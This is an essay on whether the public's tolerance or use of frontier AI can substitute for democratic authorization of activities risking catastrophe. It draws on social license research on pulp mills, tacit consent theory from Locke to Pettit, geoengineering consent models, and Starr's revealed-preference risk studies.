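# Can informal public acceptance replace democratic authorization for activities that risk catastrophe?

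## What is the difference between accepting a risk and authorizing it?

Informal acceptance of a dangerous activity means tolerating it, using or buying its products, or not protesting, without formally deciding to permit it. Democratic authorization is a decision by voters, or a body accountable to them, to permit a particular activity. They make this decision beforehand and can later revoke it. Many hazardous activities have both acceptance and authorization. A paper mill, for example, usually has a permit from a regulator and neighbors who put up with the smell. The relation between the two becomes a serious problem when an activity has not been authorized and could cause very great harm. Much of the recent argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because some of the people who build it believe it could lead to human extinction.

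In November 2025 the American television program 60 Minutes broadcast an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked him, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of OpenAI, a rival company. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He was conceding the point. He had also said that it made him "deeply uncomfortable" for a few companies and a few people to make decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he favored regulation. Congress had at that time passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to carry out safety tests, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

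The clip circulated again in November 2026. That month, Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). This time, some people answered Cooper's question for Amodei. They said that nobody votes on new technology, that anyone who dislikes AI can decline to use it, and that the public has in effect already voted by adopting it. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) ran under a headline acknowledging that no one had elected Amodei and adding "Here's Why That's OK."

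These replies make different claims. That nobody votes on new technology is a historical claim, and it shows only that authorization is uncommon. The freedom to decline a product protects people if declining also takes them out of danger, which is mostly true of cigarettes but not of a technology that could kill users and non-users alike. The claim that adoption was the vote is the boldest, because it treats many private choices as one public decision. According to CBS News, around 300,000 businesses were using Claude at the time of the interview. Each had decided that Claude was worth its price, but whether a purchase can also express consent to a risk is a separate dispute.

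### Four differences

A person can accept a risk without doing anything. An observer can't distinguish a resident who has studied a factory's emissions and decided she can live with them from one who has never heard of them. Authorizing a risk requires an act, such as voting or signing a permit, that leaves a record of who performed it. Product use is harder to classify because it is also an act, but the user has usually done no more than the resident to permit the activity behind the product.

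Acceptance is also diffuse, because no text states what people have accepted. In the American elections of November 2026, voters faced 41 local ballot measures about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. By Merchant's (2026) count in *A generative election*, all but one of the measures went against the data centers. Some of those voters presumably use AI products, but this doesn't contradict their votes, because they had not answered the ballot's specific question by using a chatbot. Anyone who treats general tolerance as the answer to a specific question has to supply that question themselves.

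Acceptance also differs from authorization in its timing. It mostly forms after an activity has begun, when people have something to react to, and this works well enough for many harms. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) examines why businesses reduce pollution more than the law requires, drawing on about 70 interviews concerning 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One mill had been receiving 300 to 350 complaints about odor a year. It spent $13 million on an odor control system that no law required, and complaints fell to about 50 for the year so far. Fixing a problem after neighbors object, as this mill did, depends on people surviving the harm and the company being able to undo it.

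The last difference is that authorization involves an identifiable body that can refuse the activity, attach conditions to it, and withdraw permission later. New Zealand's Resource Management Act gave individuals the right to make submissions about a mill's operating permit and to challenge changes to it. One manager told Gunningham and colleagues that there were 169 submissions and that 32 people spoke at public hearings. Those people could not all have got what they wanted, but they knew where to go, and the mill could not lawfully ignore the process. A contrasting case is the exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that the use of such input is "entirely up to the companies", and that the companies ask how people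 would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist.

Of the four differences, this one seems the most important, because informal action can sometimes match authorization on the others. The German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper that Greenpeace organized in the early 1990s was active and specific, and a boycott could in principle even come before the activity it opposes. But it cannot end in a ruling. Gunningham and colleagues found that communities and campaigners had no formal means of enforcing their demands and had to work through publicity, customers, lawsuits and regulators. Where such pressure was weak, a company could disregard it. One Canadian mill ignored complaints about unsightly effluent drying on a riverbank because it was confident that the local group could not do it much damage.

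Authorization also comes in degrees, so the definitions mark the two ends of a range. A statute that lets an agency approve a whole class of activities is less specific than a vote on one of them, and a permit that nobody reviews can be revoked in law but not in practice.

### Why acceptance does not by itself make an activity rightful

People arguing about AI often switch between two senses of "legitimate." An activity or institution is descriptively legitimate if people regard it as rightful, which a survey can roughly measure. It is normatively legitimate if it is actually rightful, whatever people believe, and no survey can settle that. The claim "people accept it, so it is legitimate" is nearly a tautology in the descriptive sense, but in the normative sense it needs the further premise that acceptance makes an activity rightful.

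The pulp mills show how wide the gap between accepting a risk and authorizing it can be. In November 1988, dioxins, which are persistent and toxic by-products of bleaching with chlorine, were found in shellfish near one of the Canadian mills. Protests followed, then stricter regulations. Gunningham and colleagues point out that the discovery depended on advances in analytical chemistry, and that it would have ended up as a footnote in an obscure journal if the public had not already heard that dioxin was dangerous. Before the discovery, people near the mill were in one sense accepting dioxin in their water. Learning of it changed their attitude, but it surely did not change whether the discharge was rightful.

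Acceptance also varied with people's circumstances. The study compares two mills in the same American state, under the same regulations. One, on the waterfront of a fairly large city and in view of office workers and several environmental groups, had an exemplary environmental record. The other, the main employer in a small company town, had a relatively lax one. The researchers add that in places with little industry, people may regard a foul odor as "the smell of money". This evidence is qualitative and comes from a small sample. The researchers chose some of the mills for their reputations, and they say they could not meaningfully quantify social pressure. Still, the comparison shows that neighbors who don't object to a mill may depend on it for jobs.

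A community's refusal to accept a project also does not show that the project is wrongful. *The Social Licence to Operate* (Bankes, 2015), an essay by a Canadian legal scholar, includes a special-needs school in a suburb of Calgary among the projects that may need community support. If the residents refused to accept the school, many people would say that the refusal was wrongful.

People's acceptance of a risk therefore makes it rightful only if they knew what they were accepting, could have refused without undue hardship, and included those who would bear the harm. Philosophers use "tacit consent" to mean real consent that a person gives through silence or conduct, and conditions like these distinguish it from mere silence. The argument then depends mostly on whether the conditions are met. A defender of informal acceptance has to show that they are met in the case at hand, and can't do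 so by pointing to the number of users or the absence of protest marches.

Acceptance still matters. When the people who live beside an activity keep opposing it, a government license does not solve that problem. The mining industry ran into this in the 1990s, and its response gave us "social license", the term people now use most often to say that a company has public permission.

### Social license to operate

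A social license to operate is the continuing acceptance of a company's activity by the people it affects, as distinct from the company's legal permit. The term is usually traced to Jim Cooney, an executive at the mining company Placer Dome. According to *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019), Cooney used it at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. He argued that companies needed both a legal license from the government and the support of local communities, who could grant or withhold an unwritten license of their own. A company without this unwritten license risked conflict and delay. In CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, Cooney describes this as a two-track approval process.

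Cooney did not coin the phrase, though he and many others have said he did. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) traced it to an American doctoral thesis about colleges, accepted in May 1996, and to a Shell executive's speech that June. Both used it in passing, as though it were already familiar. A British inquiry into the future of companies, which ran from 1993 to 1995, had already used "licence to operate" in much the same sense. The phrase still came from business. *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* (Cooney, 2017) observes that it began within the mining industry, though people might suppose it has its roots in civil society. *Social licence and mining* (Owen and Kemp, 2013) describes it more bluntly as an industry response to opposition.

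Early uses of the term "social license" all treat it as an addition to legal requirements. In the late 1990s, the managers of one Canadian forestry company could not find a definition, so they wrote their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law." Bankes likewise calls the social license additive, meaning that a company needs it on top of any permits the government requires. The mills that Gunningham and colleagues studied discharged on average 37 percent of the water pollutants their permits allowed. The researchers write that a company had to satisfy three licenses, a legal one, a social one, and an economic one that stood for the demands of customers and investors.

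Saying that an AI developer needs no legal authorization because it has a social license therefore reverses the term's meaning, because it treats an additional requirement as a substitute for the legal one. A distinction from Bankes helps explain how this happens. The public can demand a social license before a company acts ("You may not operate without a social license"), or the company can use the term afterwards to describe itself ("We have a social license"). Bankes thinks industry's enthusiasm for the term owes a good deal to the second use.

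The hope that public goodwill might prevent regulation did, however, appear early. Mark Goyder, who directed the British inquiry, wrote in 1993 that a dissatisfied community might decide to regulate, and that a business that could show what it was achieving would avoid regulation. Bankes describes a milder version in Alberta, where an oil sands company may reach an agreement with an affected First Nation and the regulator then cancels a scheduled hearing, because nobody left has standing to insist on one. Acceptance does replace a formal step in that case, but it is the explicit agreement of an identifiable community that gave up its right to a hearing, and the project still needs its permit.

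A more basic complaint from critics of the term is that nobody can say who issues or withdraws a social license. Rowland Harrison, a former member of Canada's National Energy Board, asked whom a company must get it from, how anyone can tell that the company has it, and when the company loses it. Bankes gives the example of the 2014 protests on Burnaby Mountain in British Columbia, where demonstrators disrupted survey work for a pipeline. It is unclear whether the licensor was the city of Burnaby or the demonstrators. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, asks "Where does one apply for a social licence?" and argues that the idea lets a vocal minority override the decisions of properly constituted democratic bodies.

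The institute was criticizing activists who say that a project lacks a social license, but its objection applies at least as strongly to companies that say they have one. If nobody issues such licenses, a developer that cites its users has no stronger claim than a protester who cites a crowd. The argument about constituted bodies also assumes that one of them has examined the project and made a decision. If none has, anyone who defers to democratic institutions has a reason to seek a decision from them.

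Vanclay thinks the concept of a social license is useful, but he also holds that local communities grant it and that a company cannot simply assert that it has one. Although obvious protest shows that the license is absent, a company cannot infer from a lack of protest that the community has granted one. This is a considerable restriction, because most evidence of informal acceptance is a lack of protest.

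### The two theses

The categorical thesis is that informal acceptance can never authorize extinction-level risk, meaning a chance, however small, that an activity kills all or nearly all human beings. Lovely holds a view of this kind. He argues that if AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, a legitimate process "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place." He calls Amodei's course a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives" and asks what people would think of an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use. Lovely also predicts that no public would vote for the project. The thesis is stronger without that prediction, which may be false, because nobody asked the public, even if a majority would have said yes.

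In the strongest version of the categorical thesis, public tolerance and use may be enough, without a vote, when harm falls mainly on people who chose the product or when the public can see the damage and stop it. The thesis holds that a risk of extinction meets neither condition, because it also falls on people who refused the product, and nobody would be left to withdraw their acceptance afterwards. Such a risk therefore needs permission beforehand from someone with the power to refuse.

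The permissive thesis is that informal acceptance can make an activity that risks catastrophe legitimate, at least until an accountable body decides otherwise. Its best defenders can argue, without treating silence as a vote, that a free society lets people act unless the law forbids it, that most technologies became legitimate in this way, and that legislatures keep the power to step in. They can add that law is slow, and an activity that had to wait for it might wait for decades. They can also cite Bankes's argument that if everyone harmed by a project could withhold permission, roads, airports and hospitals would not get built. But Bankes concludes that society needs a regulatory system to weigh the benefits against the harms, so his argument counts against individual vetoes and does little to support the view that no public decision is necessary.

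The permissive thesis would be stronger if earlier technologies of comparable danger had become legitimate with no formal decision at any stage, and if public acceptance had risen and fallen with the actual hazard. It would be weaker if acceptance depends mostly on what people can see and smell and whether they need the work, as it seems to have done around the pulp mills, or if legislatures usually stay silent for reasons other than approval. The categorical thesis would be weaker if its "however small" also forbids activities that hardly anyone thinks need a vote, or if formal bodies turn out to control danger no better than informal pressure does.

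The evidence from the mills supports both sides of that last question. An environmental manager at an American mill told Gunningham and colleagues that the federal regulator took a decade to get anything done, and that environmental groups had done far more to hold companies accountable for pollution. Yet those groups got part of their power from the law because, as the same manager said, the community could sue. At an asbestos mine Gunningham studied earlier, the regulators were so close to the company that they warned it of inspections, while dust levels were far above the legal limits. Workers and residents complained, but officials at both the company and the regulator ignored them.

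## When does silence count as consent?

Political philosophers have argued about tacit consent since the seventeenth century, mainly because many of them held that a government has authority only over people who have agreed to it, and hardly anyone has ever expressly agreed to a government. They argued that people agree by doing something they would do anyway, such as staying in the country. Those who say that the public has accepted AI by living with it make a similar argument on behalf of companies.

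### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The best-known version comes from John Locke, who argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (Locke, 1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws. This holds whether the person owns land there, lodges for a week, or is "barely travelling freely on the highway." Since Locke counts simply being in a country as consent, everyone there consents by his standard.

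Tacit consent is fairly limited in Locke's account, however. A landowner's duty to obey "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so one who sells it is free to join another commonwealth or help found one. Living quietly under a country's laws does not make anyone a member of its society, because Locke required an express promise for that. A traveler therefore agrees only to obey the laws while she is on the road. She does not give other travelers permission to endanger her, and Locke assumes that she can leave.

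David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that staying in a country does not by itself show consent to its government. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave, he wrote. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. That man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board. Hume also thought that staying expresses consent only if a person believes the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe that they owe allegiance by birth, so Hume considered it absurd to infer a choice from their staying. The truest case of tacit consent he could find was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

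Few people stand in that foreigner's position toward AI. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, object that Locke's account requires a realistic way out, which people lack if they have to deal with automated tax filing, digital identity checks or algorithmic welfare systems. They are writing about AI in public administration, where a country could in principle keep paper forms for those who want them. No country could offer a similar way out of an extinction-level risk, and moving abroad would not help.

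Hume thought a government could be legitimate without consent. He called consent the best foundation a government can have, but thought it so rare that authority must usually rest on something else. His example was England's revolution of 1688, in which a majority of seven hundred people settled the succession for nearly ten million. Hume did not doubt that most of the ten million acquiesced willingly, but he thought the matter had plainly not been left to their choice. A defender of AI developers could similarly argue that their work is legitimate because it is useful, or because no law forbids it. Either might be a good argument, but a defender who relies on it has given up the claim that the public has consented.

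### Simmons's board meeting

Silence can be real consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the standard example in a 1976 article, *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation*, which Edward discusses in *Unintentional Consent*. At the end of a company's board meeting, the chairman announces that the next mandatory meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 a.m. instead of the usual Thursday time, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. The members have consented to the change, and a member who misses the meeting can't claim that he wasn't asked.

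Simmons set five conditions for silence to count as consent. People must know that they are being asked to consent. They need a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and it must be clear to them when it ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and it must not have ruinous consequences for the objector.

Suppose a company is about to train a frontier model that some of its own staff think carries a small chance of catastrophe. The company has not asked the public for consent. Many people know that some AI developers consider their work dangerous, but this is different from knowing that somebody will treat the public's silence as consent.

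The public has not been asked a question, so there is no set period for objecting. Companies don't usually announce a training run and ask the public whether it should go ahead. People can comment on related matters, such as a draft regulation or a data center, but those are different questions. Without a deadline, people can object for as long as they like, but their silence also never becomes final. Someone who has said nothing may just not have got around to it. The company may know when an objection will come too late to make a difference, perhaps because training has started or the model is already in use, but the public usually doesn't.

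It is harder to say whether objecting is easy. Anyone in a democracy can write to a legislator in ten minutes, but an objection to a training run is easy to ignore because no one is obliged to deal with it. In a board meeting, the chairman has to deal with a member's objection before he can treat the matter as agreed.

Developers do best on the last condition, since most people in democracies can oppose AI publicly without ruining themselves. This is not true of people whose governments punish dissent, or of some AI company employees, who are among the people who know most about the risk.

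Three of the conditions fail outright because nobody asked the public for its consent. A company could try to fix this by announcing its plans, opening a period for objections, and saying what would happen if a great many people objected. But it would then need someone else to judge the objections, which would bring it close to seeking authorization.

Simmons also objects that treating residence as consent makes every government legitimate, since even the citizens of tyrannies reside in them. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons, 1979), he argues that Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau relied on residence because they wanted to show that some governments have the consent of all their citizens. Counting people's failure to stop an activity as consent creates the same problem, because every activity that continues would then have consent, including the Canadian mill's discharge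 of dioxin before anyone knew about it.

Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act in an area where normally only the person consenting is free to act. A patient can consent to her own surgery but not to surgery on the man in the next bed. Likewise, a person who says nothing about AI could at most be accepting a risk to herself.

Some philosophers think Simmons asks for too much when he says that people can only consent intentionally. Edward replies with the example of a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement of a meeting. It would be ordinary for a colleague to tell him afterwards that he hadn't objected and now had to attend. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, agrees that consent does not require an intention to consent, and uses this to defend the view that residents consent to their state's lawful actions. Puryear once walked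 into a port terminal in Barbados past a sign saying that anyone who entered was consenting to a search. He consented by entering, even though he only wanted to reach the town. He also imagines a party host who announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to pay a cleaning charge. A guest who heard this and then lost track of time still has to pay. Puryear also thinks people can consent without knowing what their conduct means, as long as they could reasonably be expected to know.

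These replies help the permissive thesis because they let silence count even when people are not paying attention, as most people are not on most subjects. But in each example, someone with authority over the situation had announced the terms. The port controls its terminal, and the host owns the house. If a stranger put up a notice in the town square saying that everyone still in town at ten o'clock owed him twenty dollars, nobody would owe him anything. AI developers have no more authority than the stranger to decide what other people's inaction means, even if their many public warnings might be called fair notice. Edward makes a similar point about the boardroom, where members may have agreed when they joined that silence would count. Citizens may have agreed to something like this with their state, but they have not agreed to it with a company. Whether a state that says nothing has permitted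 an activity is a separate question.

Puryear also has an answer to Hume. Many philosophers believe that a person can act freely even if she could not have done otherwise. If they are right, someone who stays where she is because she likes it there stays voluntarily, even if she could not have left. Hume's passenger, for example, would stay aboard voluntarily if he woke up and found that he enjoyed sailing. This seems plausible, but it only helps with people who would want AI development to go ahead in any case. It does not show that anyone who would rather opt out has consented.

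### Pettit's case for silence

In *Two Concepts of Free Speech* (2018), the political philosopher Philip Pettit makes the best case for taking silence seriously. He distinguishes speech that nobody happens to hinder from speech that the law protects. Under a regime like Nazi Germany or North Korea, people dare not speak, and the authorities can interpret their silence as acquiescence or even adoration. Observers there can't tell whether a silent person is happy or frightened. When law and social norms protect people who speak out, fear is a much less likely explanation, so observers may presume that a person who says nothing about some matter is happy with the way things are. Pettit calls this "enfranchising" silence, and adds that people become answerable for what they leave unsaid, as they are for what they say.

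Pettit's presumption supports the permissive thesis better than Locke's argument does. United States law protects critics of AI when they publish books, hold marches and call executives reckless. If most other citizens have heard these critics and do not join them, Pettit would presume that those citizens are content. It is also respectful to treat quiet people as adults who have opinions and could express them, whereas activists sometimes talk about the silent public as though it were not paying attention.

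It does depend on contentment being the likeliest explanation once fear of punishment is out of the way. Social scientists have found several others.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Even when the law protects their right to object, people may stay silent because they expect to lose. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), the political sociologist John Gaventa studied a coal-mining valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a British-owned company held most of the land. The residents were poor and had many grievances, yet for long periods they rarely challenged the company, although the First Amendment protected their speech. Gaventa traced their silence back over several generations. Their forebears had lost earlier conflicts, local institutions kept their grievances from coming up for decision, and many people came to believe they couldn't change the situation. His main reason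 for thinking they were not content is that some of them organized when their prospects improved. Organizers may instead have stirred up new grievances, and a study of one valley can't entirely rule that out. But it does show that silence can remain hard to interpret even where people have long had legal protection.

In *Representing Silence in Politics*, Brito Vieira distinguishes deliberate silence from the silence of people who are resigned to power or believe that no one will listen. Sinn Féin's members of the British parliament deliberately refuse to take their seats, and their meaning is clear. Resigned silence carries no such message, and it is unevenly spread, because speaking up takes time and money and poorer people take less part in politics. Sometimes people are treated as silent even though they have expressed a view. A 2017 survey found that 82 percent of Americans favored paid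 maternity leave, but the policy stayed off the political agenda for years, as if few people cared about it.

People may also hide what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that ordinary social pressure is enough to cause it. Someone who believes that everyone around her approves of something says she approves too, which makes approval seem even more widespread. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had hidden their discontent until they saw enough others showing theirs. Hume had noticed something similar about usurpers. Their own followers may wish them gone, but "their ignorance of each other's intention keeps them in awe."

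Pettit accepts that people in a free society may adjust the opinions they express to please the powerful or the majority, and says that we can blame them for it. Even if we can, blaming someone for hiding her opinion doesn't tell us what it is. People seem likely to hide their doubts about AI in workplaces where managers are keen on the technology. Among the general public the pressure is probably mild, and people who like AI may also keep quiet among friends who despise it.

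The free-rider problem, which Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), seems a better explanation of why most people do not protest. If a campaign for safer AI succeeds, everyone is safer, including those who stayed at home. A person who joins a march gives up her Saturday but makes almost no difference to the result, so she may stay home even if she badly wants the campaign to succeed. Olson argued that large groups suffer from this more than small ones, because each member matters less and nobody notices who is missing. A pulp mill may affect only a few hundred neighbors, who know one another and can get the smell fixed, while an extinction-level risk affects everyone alive. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance when a danger threatens more people.

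None of this shows that the quiet majority opposes AI, since the same reasoning explains why few people march in favor of it. Brito Vieira observes that politicians who claim to speak for a "silent majority", as Richard Nixon did, rely on no one being able to check. The same objection applies to campaigners who say the public is secretly appalled by AI and to executives who say it is happy. A good survey would be better evidence than either claim.

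Even so, a survey would only measure approval, and silence would only show approval if Pettit's presumption were correct. Simmons, as Edward quotes him, treats approval as irrelevant to whether someone has consented. A board member who hates early mornings has agreed to the Tuesday meeting if he didn't object when he had the chance. A woman who admires her neighbor's plans to build over their shared driveway has not agreed to anything until he asks her. Silence therefore does not give permission just by conveying approval.

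In Pettit's wider theory, people are unfree if they depend on someone else's goodwill, however kindly that person treats them. He cites Richard Price, a clergyman who supported the American colonists. Price argued that Parliament was still acting as the colonists' master when it repealed the Stamp Act without giving up the power to impose it. A population whose safety depends on a few companies choosing to be careful is in much the same position, and being content would not make it any less dependent.

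### Three models of consent

Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, raises many of the same problems. It would affect everyone, including people not yet born, and nobody could opt out of some forms of it. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of those affected. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong distinguishes three models of what this consent could be.

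Explicit consent means that people directly agree to the decision itself. It is the clearest form of permission, but it is nearly impossible to get for a global technology. Nobody can ask every living person, let alone future generations. It would also be hard to inform people properly when the scientists themselves are uncertain, or to be sure they agreed voluntarily when they would be affected even if they refused.

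Under implied consent, an observer infers that people accept a situation because they have accepted a sufficiently similar one, often using market choices as evidence. The board members' silence answered the question the chairman had asked, but here the observer applies people's answer to one question to a different one. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure on which two technologies are equally risky, and that such a measure is not much use when the probabilities are unknown. The inference also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and across areas of life. And it gives great power to whoever does the measuring, since experts can announce what the public has consented to without consulting it.

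Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, such as being fully rational and choosing in a fair setting, as in John Rawls's theory of justice. It is the easiest of the three to use because it doesn't require asking anyone. Someone who says that any sensible person would accept a small risk from AI in return for cures for most diseases is appealing to hypothetical consent.

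Ronald Dworkin objects, in an essay on Rawls, that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. Suppose I would have sold you my painting for $100 on Monday, when I didn't know what it was worth, and on Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. You can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday. That I would have agreed might be evidence that the bargain was fair, but then its fairness would be the reason to enforce it. Wong similarly concludes that hypothetical consent may be redundant, because whatever makes the conditions and the choice reasonable could justify the decision directly. He also doubts that people with very different ideas of a good life could agree on what the conditions should be.

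Hypothetical consent does seem to count in one kind of case. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unconscious, injured person, whom doctors may treat because he would have consented if he had been able to. This justification applies only when asking is impossible. Future generations can't be asked either, so anyone acting on their behalf has to guess what they would accept. People alive today can be asked, so a developer who relies on what they would say has to explain why nobody should ask them.

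Wong mainly warns against the opposite mistake. Many critics of geoengineering assume that it must be undemocratic if people can't directly and actively decide on it. He thinks this assumption comes from participatory democracy, an ideal in which decisions are legitimate only if those subject to them have taken part in deliberation. Someone who prefers representative democracy might be satisfied with hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide. Wong does not say which ideal is right, but he argues that people who insist on explicit consent need to defend their model of democracy.

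This counts against the view that AI development is illegitimate simply because individuals have not each agreed to it. It supports the permissive thesis much less. The main alternative Wong describes, taken from Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, is that decisions on geoengineering are legitimate if they come from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their rights. A representative body could meet that standard by voting, without asking any citizen individually, but some institution would still have to decide. Steve Rayner, whose work Wong draws on, associated explicit consent with direct democracy, hypothetical consent with hierarchical organizations, and implied consent with markets, where observers take what people buy as evidence of the risks they accept.

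## Does using or buying a product mean accepting its risks?

In the 1960s, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on nuclear power, tried to use what people do and buy to calculate how much danger they accept. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (Starr, 1969), he argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and its harms "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps." If so, researchers could infer those balances from accident statistics without asking the public. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

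### Starr's calculation

Starr compared the risks of activities with their benefits. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, by what people spent on them, and the benefit of things like electricity by how much they added to people's incomes.

According to Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Starr first found that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their wages, and he saw much the same relation when he compared activities across society. By this rule, an activity that brings twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. Starr also suggested that people judge other dangers against the risk of dying from disease. More people traveled by car as driving became safer, and by the 1960s the risk was slightly below that of disease. Because so many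 people drove, he thought this was probably "a true societal judgement on the acceptability of risk."

Starr even applied the method to the Vietnam War and found that the risk to society as a whole was close to the ordinary risk from disease. An average over all of society is weak evidence of what a drafted soldier had accepted.

His best-known estimate was that people will accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

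### A stricter standard for people who did not choose

Anyone who uses Starr's method to defend AI development has to decide which of these two standards applies. Suppose the users of a product would accept a one in 10,000 chance per year of dying from it. By Starr's estimate, people who get a similar benefit but did not choose the risk would accept only about a one in 10 million chance per year.

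A company can't expose its customers to a larger chance of extinction than their neighbors, so only the lower level satisfies both groups.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made a similar point about nuclear power in The Washington Post's *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970). Starr had counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station, and Lederberg took him to be using that figure as a standard for nuclear plants. Lederberg objected that he could reduce his family's risk from household electricity by paying extra for safe wiring, looking after his appliances and teaching his family to be careful, and what he spent showed what the extra safety was worth to him. He could not buy such protection from a reactor, and he was "not sure where" he could emigrate to get away from one.

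Starr replied by letter within a week (1970). He said that Lederberg had misread him, and that he had been trying to describe the balance society had struck, not to advocate it as a standard. But he agreed that Lederberg's remarks were relevant to the distinction between voluntary and involuntary exposure, which he called "a principal point of my paper."

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Starr, in later work, thought a technologist's role in a democracy ended with quantifying the risk. He saw experts making the decisions themselves as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West apply this criticism to today's AI developers, who they argue are setting their own limits on acceptable danger. They don't argue that the danger is enormous, because they consider existential risk from AI speculative.

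They also cite Starr's recommended limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought was roughly the level of everyday risk people normally accept. A 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years averages 1,000 deaths a year per million people, ten times his limit, so an AI developer who thinks the risk is that high can't appeal to Starr for support.

### Problems with the numbers

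Starr's figures did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen refitted the curves to his data. They pointed out that a miner's wage is mostly payment for the work, with only a small part for the danger. When they subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, the third-power relation became almost a straight line. Larger coal mines also tended to pay better than smaller ones despite having lower accident rates, so pay clearly depended on more than risk.

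Otway and Cohen's comparison of activities across society also differed from Starr's. They found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. If the benefit doubled, people would accept about three and a half times the risk in the voluntary case and 64 times in the involuntary one. Starr's rule gave eight times for both. The involuntary curve rested on just three points, for cars, commercial flights and electric power. Otway and Cohen had dropped a fourth, for natural hazards, because Starr had assigned it no benefit and placed it arbitrarily. Their two curves also crossed, which is hard to reconcile with a constant 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

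Otway and Cohen did not claim that their own exponents were better. The curve is fitted to so few activities that moving one point changes it a great deal, and a different assumption could easily move one. For example, Starr estimated that electricity was worth about $1,000 a year to each American, but Otway and Cohen got about $100 at most when they used the output of the utilities industry instead.

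They also doubted that the spread of driving showed that people accepted its risk. While participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation. Many people may have started driving simply because they could now afford a car.

The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks survives these criticisms. Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure seem to matter a good deal to people, and rejected only the attempt to measure how much. So there is still reason to think a risk imposed on non-users needs a stricter standard, but Starr's data can't show how much stricter.

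A more basic problem is that accident statistics measure how dangerous an activity was, but people decide based on how dangerous they think it is. The Canadian mill's neighbors, who knew nothing about the dioxin, would have appeared in Starr's data as accepting it. Starr himself warned that "authorities or dogma" could distort the public's acceptance of involuntary risks.

### Asking people directly

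A simpler way to find out whether people accept the risks they live with is to ask them. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published a survey of 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their husbands. The respondents were asked about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. They said whether each was too risky, about right, or safe enough that it could be riskier.

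If Starr was right that society had already found acceptable balances, most of the answers should have been "about right." *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that only 40 percent were. In 50 percent of the judgments, the activity should have been safer, and in 10 percent it could have been riskier. The instructions defined an unacceptable risk as one that called for serious action, such as legislation to restrict the activity. The respondents were living with these risks, and presumably taking some of them every day, but in half of their judgments they wanted something done about them.

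The survey did give Starr some support on another point. The level of risk that respondents would accept, as worked out by the researchers, was somewhat higher for activities respondents thought more beneficial. The correlations were modest, at 0.42 among people who rated the risks first and 0.31 among those who rated the benefits first.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. In 66 percent of the judgments, the current risk was rated acceptable, and in only 26 percent, participants said the activity should be safer. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit had disappeared. The higher rate of acceptance seems to support Starr, but the researchers think the likelier explanation is that regulation or better technology had made many of the activities safer. If so, people accepted these risks after they had been reduced, and it would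 be wrong to say that people had accepted the higher levels all along.

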